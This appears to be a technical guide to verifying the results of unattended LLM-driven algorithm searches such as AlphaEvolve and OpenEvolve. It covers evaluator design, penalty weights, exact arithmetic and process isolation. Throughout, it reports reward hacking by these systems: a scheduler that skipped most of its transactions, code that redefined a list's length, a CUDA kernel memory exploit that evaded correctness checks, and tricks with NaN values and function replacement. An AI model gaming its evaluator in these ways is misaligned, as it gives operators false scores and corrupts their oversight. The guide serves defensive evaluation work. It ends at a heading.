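# Verification and stopping rules for unattended algorithm search

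## How an unattended algorithm search works

An unattended algorithm search is an automated process that looks for better algorithms by rewriting programs, testing them and building on the ones that score best, with no person approving the individual steps. A large language model (a neural network trained on text and code that can write programs) rewrites the programs. The evaluator, which is ordinary code, runs each new program and returns a score. Researchers have used such searches to find new mathematical constructions, faster ways to multiply matrices and better scheduling rules for data centres. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) calls these systems "evolutionary coding agents".

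The score only approximates what the operators want, so a search can raise it without producing a better algorithm. If nobody is watching, the search will keep doing so until something stops it.

The example throughout is the task of placing 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A computer can check an arrangement in an instant, but finding a good one is hard. The best human result was 2.634. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search system of the same name, built at Google DeepMind, reached about 2.635.

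### One cycle

A run is one independent search from start to finish. Before it starts, the operators write the evaluator and supply a first program, which can be crude. For example, a program that places 26 circles of radius 1/12 on a six-by-six grid is valid and scores 26/12, about 2.17. The search then runs as a loop, which Novikov and colleagues condense into six lines of code.

The loop begins by drawing a parent program from the population, the store of programs scored so far, usually along with a few other good programs. It then assembles a prompt from the problem description, these programs' code and scores, and an instruction to propose an improvement. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used a simpler prompt. It showed the model two programs, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, followed by only the heading of version 2, for the model to complete (Romera-Paredes,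 Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*).

The model returns an edit, typically a list of passages to find and the text to replace them with. For the circles, one edit might shift alternate rows of the grid sideways, and a later one might replace the grid with a numerical optimiser that adjusts centres and radii. Applying the edit to the parent produces a candidate, which is a new program that has not yet been scored. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs across four search systems and found that about 30% of the code lines added were exact copies of lines that the search had deleted earlier.

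Next, the evaluator runs the candidate. In the circle task, the evaluator receives 26 centres and 26 radii, checks that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap, and returns the sum of the radii. FunSearch discards programs that exceed their time or memory limits or produce invalid output. AlphaEvolve can also order its tests from easy to hard to reject weak candidates early, which matters when a full evaluation may take on the order of 100 compute-hours. Finally, the loop stores the candidate with its score, and the candidate can then serve as a parent.

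*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim of the search as finding the program x that maximizes E(x), the score the evaluator returns for x. This objective does not include what the operators intended when they wrote E.

### Parent selection and islands

If a search always takes the best program as the parent, every new candidate descends from one early success and the search stops trying other ideas. Most systems therefore choose the parent partly at random. FunSearch draws a program with score s with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where a lower "temperature" T favours high scores more strongly. Between two programs that score 2.60 and 2.63, the odds favour the better one by about 1.35 to 1 at T = 0.1 and by about 20 to 1 at T = 0.01. FunSearch lowers T as its store of programs fills up and then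 resets it, so the search alternates between sampling widely and concentrating on high scorers. Among programs with identical scores, it favours shorter ones.

Many systems also split the population into islands, groups of programs that evolve separately, so one island can refine neat rows of circles while another works on irregular layouts. If the islands never exchanged anything, an island stuck on a poor idea would keep using its share of the budget on it, and a good idea would stay where it arose. FunSearch therefore wipes the worse half of the islands every four hours and restarts each wiped island with the best program from a surviving one.

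OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, keeps programs in separate populations, called islands, and copies the best ones between them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) gives its settings as five islands in a ring, each holding at most five programs, with the top 10% of every island copied to its neighbours after every 50 candidates. OpenEvolve picks a parent from the top fifth by score 70% of the time, and on a full island the top fifth is a single program. The highest-scoring program therefore quickly becomes the ancestor of most new candidates on its island and is then copied to neighbouring islands, whether or not its score is valid.

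### From FunSearch to a cloud service

FunSearch, released in December 2023, evolved one short function at a time and needed about a million model samples to get its results. One result was a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. AlphaEvolve, released in May 2025, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and can optimize several metrics at once. It needs only thousands of samples because it uses much stronger models.

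Open versions came soon after; *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. ShinkaEvolve raised the circle-packing record from AlphaEvolve's 2.63586276 to 2.635983283.

In the systems so far, the model answers once per candidate and never sees its program run before the evaluator scores it. The next change was to use a coding agent as the proposer. A coding agent is a language model with access to files and a command line, so it can run its program, read the errors and fix them before submitting anything. Ishibashi and colleagues built a search called Vesper around such agents and compared it with OpenEvolve, using the same OpenAI model and the same budget of 40 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Vesper produced an average of 338 candidates per run and reached 2.63599, while OpenEvolve produced 1,510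 and reached 2.54142. To five decimals, OpenEvolve's score equals 2.5 + 0.1(√2 − 1), the score of a five-by-five grid of circles of radius 0.1 with a 26th circle in one of the gaps. The comparison used only two runs per setting, but the difference in scores is large.

Google announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve as a cloud service in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and opened it to all customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Google hosts the population and the models, while the customer runs the evaluator and sends back the scores. One experiment can generate up to 100,000 programs and run for up to seven days (Google Cloud, *AlphaEvolve API reference*). The service maximises every metric it receives, so a customer who wants a low response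 time must submit it as a negative number.

### What people no longer read

An engineer who improves an algorithm by hand reads each change before building on it. In the early automated searches, people still read some of the results. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read a program that FunSearch had found, noticed a symmetry in how it treated its inputs, restricted the next search to symmetric solutions and got a better result. In 2025, Google's engineers also examined AlphaEvolve's final output. Chip designers validated a circuit change, and experts confirmed that a piece of optimised low-level code was correct for all possible inputs.

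Nobody reads the programs in between this way, because there are too many. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. A single experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. The mathematicians mostly looked at the score chart, pictures of the constructions and short machine-written summaries. These checks caught a fair number of problems. One participant reported that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

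The cloud service does not require even this much. It marks a program as completed and adds it to the pool of possible parents once the customer's evaluator returns a score. In an unattended search, nobody looks at the chart either, and the score alone decides which programs survive.

### When the score and the goal come apart

The *search score* is the number the loop maximises. The *intended goal* is what the operators want from the algorithm, whether or not the evaluator measures it. *Divergence* is a rise in the search score while performance on the intended goal stalls or falls. The general reason to expect it is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

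In circle packing, for example, some evaluators accept tiny overlaps because computers round numbers. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), OpenEvolve's evaluator tolerates overlaps up to 10⁻⁶, ShinkaEvolve's up to 10⁻⁷, and AlphaEvolve's none. If every radius in a legal packing of 26 circles grows by half of 10⁻⁶, no overlap exceeds OpenEvolve's tolerance. Its evaluator accepts the result even though the arrangement is no longer a valid packing, and the score, which is the sum of the radii, rises by 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013. This small gain matters when records are close. Vesper's 2.63599 and ShinkaEvolve's 2.635983283 differ by less than that, so nobody can rank the two without knowing which tolerance each evaluator applied.

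The tolerance is a case of *a score that omits part of the goal*. The evaluator works as written but doesn't check everything the operators want. Omissions can be much larger. If the operators want a program that packs any number of circles, an evaluator that tests only the 26-circle case gives full marks to a program that just outputs 26 memorised positions. Novikov and colleagues mention a program's simplicity as another property that is hard to capture in an evaluator.

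When *a candidate tampers with its measurement*, the score is false even by the evaluator's own definition. One of the mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the candidate's code supplies. Such a program is an exploit, a candidate that scores highly through a flaw in the evaluator and not by solving the problem. Vesper, run without a reviewer for exploits, recorded circle-packing scores above 10¹⁰. The score is the sum of the radii of 26 circles in a unit square, which cannot exceed 13 because no radius can exceed 1/2. Ishibashi and colleagues do not explain how those candidates got these scores. When the reviewer was switched on, it flagged roughly 8% to 17% of the stronger model's candidates.

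Divergence can also come from *the selection of lucky scores*, even when the evaluator is sound and the candidate does not exploit it. Many packing programs start from random positions, so their scores vary from run to run. If the loop scores thousands of these programs once each and keeps the highest scorer, the winning score reflects both quality and luck. Operators who want a single good packing can keep the one they have, since luck does not make it worse, but those who want a program that packs well every time should expect a lower score on the next run.

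Fixing one of these causes does little to fix the others. Running a candidate ten times averages out luck but repeats any omission in every run. Blocking the candidate's access to the evaluator's code prevents much tampering, but the 26 memorised positions still get full marks.

### Independent verification

*Independent verification* is a check that does not rely on the evaluator's code, data or judgement and that the search has not optimised against. Running the evaluator again does not count, even if it is done repeatedly. For the circles, a second programmer could write a checker that reads the final centres and radii as exact fractions and tests each of the 325 pairs for (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)², plus four wall conditions per circle. This needs no square roots, rounding or tolerance. The checker stops being independent and becomes part of the evaluator once operators feed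 its verdicts back into the search, for example by using them to choose parents or pasting them into prompts.

Checks on a search's result can be more or less independent of the evaluator, as one of AlphaEvolve's results shows. The search developed a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, scoring candidates in a simulator fed with historical workloads. Engineers then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. This test did not depend on the evaluator's data, but it still depended on the evaluator's code if the same simulator did the scoring. After the rollout, they measured the real machines, without relying on the simulator, and found that the rule recovered on average 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources.

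| Stage of the loop | What happens | Failure it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the evaluator | Operators turn the intended goal into a search score | The score omits part of the goal |
| Choosing a parent | The loop draws a program, favouring high scores | An exploit or a lucky scorer becomes the ancestor of most new candidates |
| Prompting the model | The loop shows the model earlier programs and their scores | The prompt presents an exploit as an example to improve on |
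| Producing a changed program | The model edits the parent | The edit targets a flaw in the evaluator, or restores code that the search had already dropped |
| Running and scoring | The evaluator executes the candidate and returns a number | The candidate alters its own measurement, or scores well by chance |
| Storing | The candidate joins the population | An exploit enters with nobody having read it |
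| Exchange between islands | High scorers replace or join programs elsewhere | One island's exploit spreads to the others |
| Returning the best program | Operators receive the highest scorer of the run | The top score overstates how well the program will do in use |

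## Designing the score: validity checks, tests and performance

Before launching an unattended search, the operators have to decide what the evaluator rejects and what it rewards. Google Cloud's 2026 guide for users of its AlphaEvolve service, *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, divides this job into three successive steps. Validation checks whether the code may run, verification checks whether it is correct, and evaluation measures how well it performs.

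### Three checks in order

Before running the candidate's main code, the evaluator parses the program, tries to compile it and looks for security violations. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* adds policy checks, such as whether a working program meets the organisation's security and compliance rules. If any of these checks fails, the evaluator skips the other two stages and returns a very large negative number, which takes the program out of the search. Google Cloud suggests values from −10,000 to −10¹². The size of this penalty matters when the search minimises a quantity, because the score is then the negative of that quantity. If a program that does not compile gets −100,000, a working program with a value of 150,000 scores −150,000 and ranks below the broken one.

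Verification runs the candidate through correctness tests in an isolated environment. For the circles, the tests check that there are the right number, that they stay inside the walls and that they don't overlap. Verification returns either the number of tests passed or the share, so passing four out of five gives 4 or 0.8.

Evaluation measures performance, which for the circles is the sum of the radii. Operators measure it directly where they can, and otherwise use a formula or a simulation. Google Cloud advises computing this number in ordinary code, never with a language model. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited.

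The evaluator then returns the total score, its components and text about what went wrong. Google Cloud describes failure logs both as text for future prompts and as material for later analysis that the search does not use, so it is safer to assume that the model receives them. If an error message includes the expected answer to a test, the model can use that answer in the next candidate.

### Partial credit and penalties

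An all-or-nothing test gives the same result to a program with one small bug and to a program that does nothing useful, so the loop has no basis for choosing the better one to build on. Google Cloud therefore recommends partial credit, and soft penalties even for limits that the final program must never break. Georgiev and his co-authors similarly found, in a problem about arranging seven equal cylinders so that they all touch one another, that a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs. The distance score also rewards pairs that are getting closer but don't yet touch.

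Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that when the objective is score − w × penalty, the search may raise the total by ignoring the constraint. Suppose a legal packing of the 26 circles scores 2.60, and the penalty is the total depth by which circles overlap each other or extend past the walls. The same packing with one radius enlarged by 0.02, so that the circle overlaps one neighbour by 0.02, has a raw score of 2.62.

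| Weight w | Legal packing | Overlapping packing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 − 0.01 = 2.61 |
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.62 − 0.02 = 2.60 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 2.62 − 0.04 = 2.58 |

At a weight of 0.5 the illegal packing wins and becomes a favoured parent.

With this penalty, any weight w above 1 ensures that an illegal arrangement never has the highest score. Suppose an illegal arrangement has its centres inside the square, a raw score S and a total overlap depth P. Shrinking the circles just enough to remove each overlap in turn reduces the radii by at most P in total, so the resulting legal packing scores at least S − P. The illegal arrangement scores S − wP, which is lower because w is above 1.

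The same argument fails if the penalty is the *area* of the overlap. When one of two touching circles of radius 0.1 grows by 0.02, the overlap has an area of about 0.0012, and the weight must exceed about 16 for the growth to lower the score. When it grows by only 0.0002, the area is about 0.0000012 and the weight must exceed about 168. Making the overlap a hundred times shallower raises the necessary weight about tenfold, so for any fixed weight, a small enough overlap still raises the score. Google Cloud's main remedy, increasing the weight substantially, would make the violations here smaller but would not eliminate them.

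Its other remedy is to state in the problem description that solutions which violate the constraint are invalid regardless of score. This may change what the model proposes, but it doesn't change how the loop selects programs, so a program that violates the constraint still outranks the programs that satisfy it.

A better approach is to choose the penalty so that breaking a rule can never raise the score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* gives an example in which AlphaEvolve looked for a large set A of whole numbers between 1 and N such that no pair breaks a certain rule. The score was the size of A divided by N, minus the number of pairs that break the rule. The first part cannot exceed 1 and each bad pair subtracts 1, so any set with a positive score is valid.

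Most tasks allow a similar arrangement if partial credit only ranks incorrect programs against each other. Let p be the share of tests a candidate passes and q its performance, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Validation fails | −10¹² |
| The candidate fails at least one test | p − 1 |
| The candidate passes every test | q |

A program that passes four of five tests gets −0.2. However fast it runs, it ranks below every correct program, but above a program that passes no tests, which gets −1. The loop can still build on a nearly correct program, and the operators don't have to calibrate a weight. Google Cloud's architecture is similar, because only programs that pass verification go on to the performance stage. But this kind of scoring enforces only the requirements that have tests.

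### The scheduler that skipped its work

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) came across a missing test while comparing three search strategies: OpenEvolve, EvoX (which also evolves its rule for choosing parents) and AdaEvolve (which adapts its search as it goes). Each strategy got 40 runs of 200 iterations per task, with the same language model and evaluator. One task, from a public benchmark, was to order transactions to minimize the makespan, the time the schedule takes to finish. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan).

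The evaluator used three workloads of 100 transactions each. Its validity check tested whether the list a program returned was a permutation of the transaction numbers in that same list, rather than of those in the workload. A list with a single transaction therefore passed.

AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 297. Its makespan was 46, which gives a score of 1,000,000 / 47 = 21,277, about four times the best earlier result. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs did this. OpenEvolve's best program completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third.

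| Strategy | Average score of one run | Best score in 40 runs | Makespan of the best program | Transactions it scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |

Ranked by their best program in 40 runs, the strategies place higher the more work that program skipped. EvoX ranks last, and its best program is the only one that did all the work.

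The flaw probably distorts the single-run averages too. If the two AdaEvolve runs that exploited it each scored about 21,277, then the other 38 averaged about 3,900, and excluding those two would move AdaEvolve from first place to last. The new ranking could still be wrong, because other runs may also have dropped a few transactions unnoticed.

More runs exposed the flaw because the exploit was rare. The comparison keeps only the highest score, so one run that uses the exploit is enough to determine the result. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs used it, so a run picked at random has a 5% chance of being one of them. The chance that at least one of three runs uses it is 1 − (37 × 36)/(40 × 39), or about 15%, and for ten runs it is about 44%. Researchers in this field usually report one to three runs, so most of them would have missed it.

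Oved and colleagues also report that AdaEvolve's score on this task peaked at 40 iterations, and they conclude that longer runs waste budget. But the peak score came from the exploit, so 40 iterations may simply be how long the search took to find the gap in the evaluator. It is little evidence of how long a search takes to find a good scheduler. The result does suggest that operators could test the evaluator with little compute by launching many short trial runs before the unattended search and having a person read the winning program from each.

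The missing check takes one line. If the transactions carry the numbers 0 to 99, it is:

```python
def covers_workload(schedule, n_transactions):
    return sorted(schedule) == list(range(n_transactions))
```

The evaluator must take `n_transactions` from the workload, here 100. The function then rejects a schedule with missing, repeated or invented transactions. The original check went wrong because it used the candidate's own answer to decide what counted as complete.

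A penalty for each missing transaction would work less well than the banded score, because an operator who sets the penalty from the exploits found so far can make it too small by a factor of almost 60. The program that scored 21,277 omits 297 transactions, so a penalty of 57 points each removes 16,929 points, just enough to push it below EvoX's valid score of 4,386. But an empty schedule has a makespan of 0, for which the formula gives 1,000,000 points, and it would still have 982,900 after losing 57 for each of 300 missing transactions. Pushing it below 4,386 takes about 3,319 points per transaction. The banded score avoids this problem by treating coverage as another test.

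### Numerical tolerance and exact arithmetic

The coverage check compares whole numbers, so rounding errors can't affect it. Geometry is harder to check. An evaluator with no tolerance may reject legal circle packings because of rounding, but the search can exploit a tolerance to gain extra score, as with OpenEvolve's circle evaluator.

The tolerance does less harm if it makes the check stricter. One of the AlphaEvolve problems asked how far a stack of n blocks can extend past the edge of a table. The evaluator required the centre of mass of the whole stack to lie inside the edge by more than a set tolerance. AlphaEvolve found the textbook formula, ½(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), and its program then subtracted exactly twice the tolerance from every position. Because the tolerance made the check stricter, the result was a stable stack that extended slightly less than the maximum. With a lenient tolerance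 on the same condition, the same approach could have produced a stack that falls over.

For the circles, a strict evaluator would require a gap of at least 10⁻⁹ between neighbours and at every wall. A program with a valid packing can meet this requirement by shrinking each radius by 10⁻⁹, which lowers the score by 0.000000026. Rounding errors in double-precision arithmetic are millions of times smaller than the gap, so they cannot make overlapping circles pass.

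Besides rounding errors, a numerical check can miss violations that occur between its sample points. In the first problem that Georgiev and his co-authors tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated the necessary integrals numerically. The search always found a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score. If they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, so the search couldn't exploit behavior between samples. This restriction excludes all other functions, but AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds on several related problems under it.

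Another evaluator gave falsely good scores because it joined points with straight lines. The problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain at each density of links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, and the evaluator plotted each as a point, connected neighbouring points and measured the area under the line, treating a smaller area as better. The true boundary rises above the straight line between some points, so the line passes through combinations of density and triangle count that no network can achieve. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to exploit this error as much as it could, and the area came out smaller than the proven minimum. The mathematicians replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold everywhere between the points, and the search then converged to the right answer.

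They could recognise the impossible score because a theorem already gave the optimum. Operators can set up this kind of check deliberately by running a new evaluator on a version of the task with a known answer before they trust it on an open one.

Exact arithmetic removes rounding, but it is slower or less general. For one problem about functions and their frequencies, Georgiev and his co-authors wrote two checkers: a fast one that uses ordinary rounded numbers, which they call leaky, and a slower, more reliable one that uses exact fractions. Rounded numbers did not work for a problem about how often points and lines can meet, because the checker has to determine whether a point lies exactly on a line. The team therefore restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes and intercepts, which made the check exact but excluded some arrangements.

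An approximate answer is good enough if someone has proved that its error is small enough to guarantee an exact solution. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that all of them touch a central one, beating the previous record of 592. The search scored each arrangement by the total overlap between spheres. Once this fell below roughly 10⁻²⁰, simple mathematical results guaranteed that an exact solution existed nearby. For another problem, about spreading points evenly over a sphere, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* accepts errors below 10⁻⁸ and leaves the proof to future work, so those results remain candidates.

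A search can run the fast check on every candidate and the exact check only on a candidate that is about to become the incumbent. Few candidates improve on the incumbent, so even a slow exact check adds little to the total running time. For new mathematics, Google Research's *AI as a research partner* requires either a computer-checkable proof of correctness or certification by a domain expert.

### Cheap stand-in evaluators

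Some tasks have no fast check. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how long different kinds of result take to verify. Confirming AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication method takes less than a millisecond. Testing a battery charging schedule on physical cells takes about four days, and simulating a large data-centre network takes 11 to 27 hours. Checks that take hours or days are too slow for a search that needs thousands of evaluations, so engineers often train a fast model to predict the real score and use its predictions in the search.

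When a search optimizes a fixed stand-in of this kind, the predicted score can easily diverge from the real measurement. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with a fluorescent protein for which laboratory measurements of many variants already exist. They trained a stand-in on variants close to the natural protein and let a search follow its predictions. As the search moved away from the training variants, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

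Their system, Janus, keeps the stand-ins but takes away their power to admit programs. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes new candidates from parents that have already passed a real evaluation.
2. Several stand-in evaluators, which are themselves programs written by a language model, predict each candidate's score and its chance of being valid. The candidate goes into a waiting pool.
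3. At regular intervals, Janus picks a candidate from the pool. It favours those with a high predicted score, those on which the stand-ins are uncertain and those unlike anything in the population.
4. Janus discards the predictions and runs the real evaluation. Only a valid result lets the candidate enter the population or replace the incumbent.
5. The result also updates the credit of the stand-ins that recommended the candidate, and Janus periodically refits them to the accumulated results.

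A stand-in that overrates bad programs can waste real evaluations, but it cannot put a bad program among the parents. The opposite error is harder to notice, because a good idea that every stand-in underrates stays in the pool without a real evaluation. Janus therefore sometimes sends a new candidate to the real evaluation without ranking it first.

Janus scores each stand-in against past results, mainly on whether its top few choices include the best programs, and gives little weight to average accuracy. It then blends this score with the stand-in's recent record among similar candidates. The recent record gets a weight of n/(n + κ), where n is the number of the stand-in's recommendations among those candidates that have had a real evaluation, and κ is a constant that the operators set. A new stand-in is therefore judged on its score against past results, and its recent record counts for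 more as n grows, eventually outweighing that score.

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with an ordinary search that sent every candidate to the real evaluation, running each method three times on each of five design tasks. They counted the real evaluations needed to reach 99% of the ordinary search's final improvement. Janus needed 32 instead of 82 on battery charging and 3 instead of 15 on reactor control, but 40 instead of 48 on the design of an optical component. The average saving was 59.1%. A more conventional stand-in for the real evaluation, a statistical model fitted to numerical summaries of the code, did worse than no stand-in on four of the five tasks.

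The "real" evaluations in these tests, including the one for batteries, were also simulations. Janus protects a search from errors in its stand-ins for those evaluations, but not from errors in the simulations. If the battery simulator leaves out a way that batteries wear out, Janus will admit programs that exploit the omission, just as an ordinary search would.

A stand-in can be a trained model, but operators also use one when they test a program on small problems and extrapolate to large ones. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) searched for solvers for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of three-part conditions. One of their scores fitted a curve to a solver's running times on smaller problems and predicted its running time at 2,000 variables. A solver that had never run on more than 320 variables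 ranked second because its few data points fit the curve almost perfectly, while a solver that had worked at 1,810 variables ranked sixth.

Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by combining 42 scoring functions, giving more weight to those that agree with the rest. The combined ranking placed the barely tested solver 172nd out of 414. But the same language model wrote the scoring functions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can reinforce a bias that most of the functions share. The combination was also not clearly better than the single extrapolating score at guiding the search. With the single score, one run found the fastest solver they measured, and another got stuck at 640 variables.

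As a simpler safeguard, their study also compared the searches by the largest problem size at which a solver had solved more than half of the test cases within its budget. Predicted results did not count. A search that tests on small problems before large ones can apply the same principle by recording which stage produced each score and never letting a score from small problems replace one from large problems.

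### What a second person should review

Someone other than the author should review the correctness tests first. The author will soon notice a test that is too strict, because the log fills with rejected candidates, but a test that is too lax or missing raises the score, which looks like success. The author is also unlikely to find a missing test, because someone who forgot that a schedule must contain every transaction will not think to test for it. The reviewer should list the requirements from the task description before opening the evaluator's code, then look for the test that enforces each one.

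The reviewer should next check the scoring formula and any penalty weights by working out by hand the score for an empty answer, for the smallest possible answer and for the violation of each rule that would raise the score most. If theory sets an upper limit, such as 13 for the sum of the radii, the evaluator should reject any score above it.

Numerical code needs a reviewer who knows the mathematics of the task and can judge, for every tolerance, sample grid and interpolation, whether an error would favour the candidate. If the search uses stand-ins or staged tests, the reviewer should also trace every route by which a program can enter the population and confirm that each includes the real evaluation. A separate review should check that the candidate is isolated from the evaluator. Reviewing the syntax and style checks can wait, because a mistake in them will usually lose a few good candidates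 but not corrupt the score.

As well as reading the code, the reviewer should submit deliberately wrong programs through the interface the search will use, because a correct check does nothing if the evaluator never calls it. These should include a program that returns nothing, one that schedules a single transaction, and one whose circles overlap by slightly more than the rules allow. If any of them scores higher than a valid program, the search is not ready to start.

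## Running candidates so that they cannot alter their own measurement

A correct score formula can still return a false score if the candidate can alter what the formula depends on. Suppose the circle evaluator is a Python program that loads the candidate, calls it, and then checks the circles and adds up their radii. The evaluator and candidate then share one process, which is a running program with its own memory. Python lets any code in a process replace functions that other code in that process will call later, so the candidate can replace the overlap check with one that always passes. The evaluator would then accept 26 circles of radius 1/2 stacked on top of one another and correctly calculate the sum of their radii as 13.

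A candidate that can write to the evaluator's folder can change the tests. One that shares memory with a reference solution may find the right answer there, and one that controls the clock can make slow code look fast. NIST, the US standards agency, considers the risk of gaming particularly acute when a model can write and run code, as it does in every cycle of an algorithm search. Exploits can also arise by accident, because parent selection will favour even one edit in thousands that happens to disturb the evaluator and raise the score.

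### The CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an automated search for faster kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for writing them. The search used KernelBench, a public benchmark of 250 operations written with the PyTorch library. Language models translated each operation into a kernel and then evolved it for speed. The evaluator compared the kernel's output with PyTorch's and calculated the speedup by dividing PyTorch's running time by the kernel's.

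*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch for 186 of the 250 operations, with a median speedup of 1.52 among those 186 and speedups of 50 or more for a few operations. Sakana AI's claim of kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch drew more attention, as Halfacree (2025) recounts in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company had already thrown out some early results because the kernels reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. It had also tested its top kernels on a range of inputs and checked them for exploits.

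These checks were not enough. Outsiders who tested the published kernels could not confirm the speedups. One of them, known on Twitter as main_horse, helped establish that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. This happened in a small percentage of cases according to the paper, and in "a number of cases" according to the company's public statement. By 24 February Sakana AI had apologised, tightened the evaluator and its timing, and promised a revised paper. The company added that the search could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

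Seven months later the company published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels under varied conditions and times them in several ways. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) first ran their search on 200 of the old KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x. When they excluded the tasks they judged flawed, the average fell to 1.49x.

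Many of those flaws had nothing to do with tampering. One of the largest speedups announced in February, about 57 times, was for multiplying a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only rescales each row, so it takes N × M multiplications for a matrix with N rows and M columns. The PyTorch version treated the diagonal matrix as a full one, which takes about N² × M. A kernel can run 50 times faster than that baseline with a correct answer and accurate timing. Isolation protects the measurement of both running times, but the operators still have to choose a sensible baseline.

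### Separate processes and separate memory

The basic protection is to run each candidate in its own process and to score only the data it sends back:

```python
start = time.perf_counter()
result = subprocess.run(isolated_command, input=json.dumps(case),
                        capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=60)
seconds = time.perf_counter() - start
score = check_and_sum(json.loads(result.stdout))
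```

`isolated_command` starts the candidate under a user account with no rights over the evaluator. The candidate can replace any function in its own process, but the overlap check runs in a separate process, where the functions are unchanged.

The data must come back in a format that cannot carry code. JSON, used above, holds only simple values such as text, numbers and lists. Python's pickle format can run code while it loads, which would let the candidate's code run in the evaluator's process. One of AlphaEvolve's users found a trick that used a list with a redefined length. JSON would have prevented this too, because the evaluator would have received an ordinary list.

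Python's JSON reader accepts the special value NaN ("not a number"), and checking whether NaN is smaller or larger than any number always returns false. An evaluator that rejects circles only when the distance between them is too small will therefore accept circles with NaN values, so it should first confirm that every value is finite.

In a search for GPU kernels, if the evaluator runs the reference solution first and then releases its memory, the candidate may receive the same memory with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that does nothing would then pass. The evaluator can prevent this by running the candidate first, in a process that ends before the reference solution starts.

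A separate process does not protect the disk or the network, which both processes can still reach unless the operators restrict them.

### Read-only files and fixed code

Operators can make the evaluator's code, its test data and the record of past scores read-only for the account that runs candidates. A candidate then cannot change these files, but it can still read them and copy any expected answers they contain. Those answers therefore belong somewhere the account cannot open.

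Hiding the scoring code from the language model also seems to help. Google Cloud advises putting this code in a separate file that the model never sees. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some models gamed certain tasks in every attempt when they could see the scoring function (reported in Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

Searches that use coding agents also need to protect the project files, because an agent can change them before its candidate reaches the evaluator. Vesper, the agent-based search from the circle-packing comparison, gives each agent its own working copy of the project, which stops parallel agents from overwriting each other's work. But according to Ishibashi and colleagues, the copied project contains the evaluation code as well as the algorithm, so each agent has access to a copy of the evaluator. An agent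 can safely test its work with that copy as long as the official score comes from a clean copy that it cannot write to. Operators can also compare the test files before and after each session. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses this comparison as one of three ways to detect cheating by coding agents.

Many searches let the model change only a marked region of the program. Google Cloud recommends checking that everything outside the region is unchanged, by comparing either the text or the parsed structure of the code. A simpler method is to copy the region's contents into a clean original, which discards any other edits. Neither method detects code inside the region that replaces an outside function at runtime. Catching that requires a separate process, and even that fails if the candidate produces the evidence the evaluator relies on.

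### The program that removed its own markers

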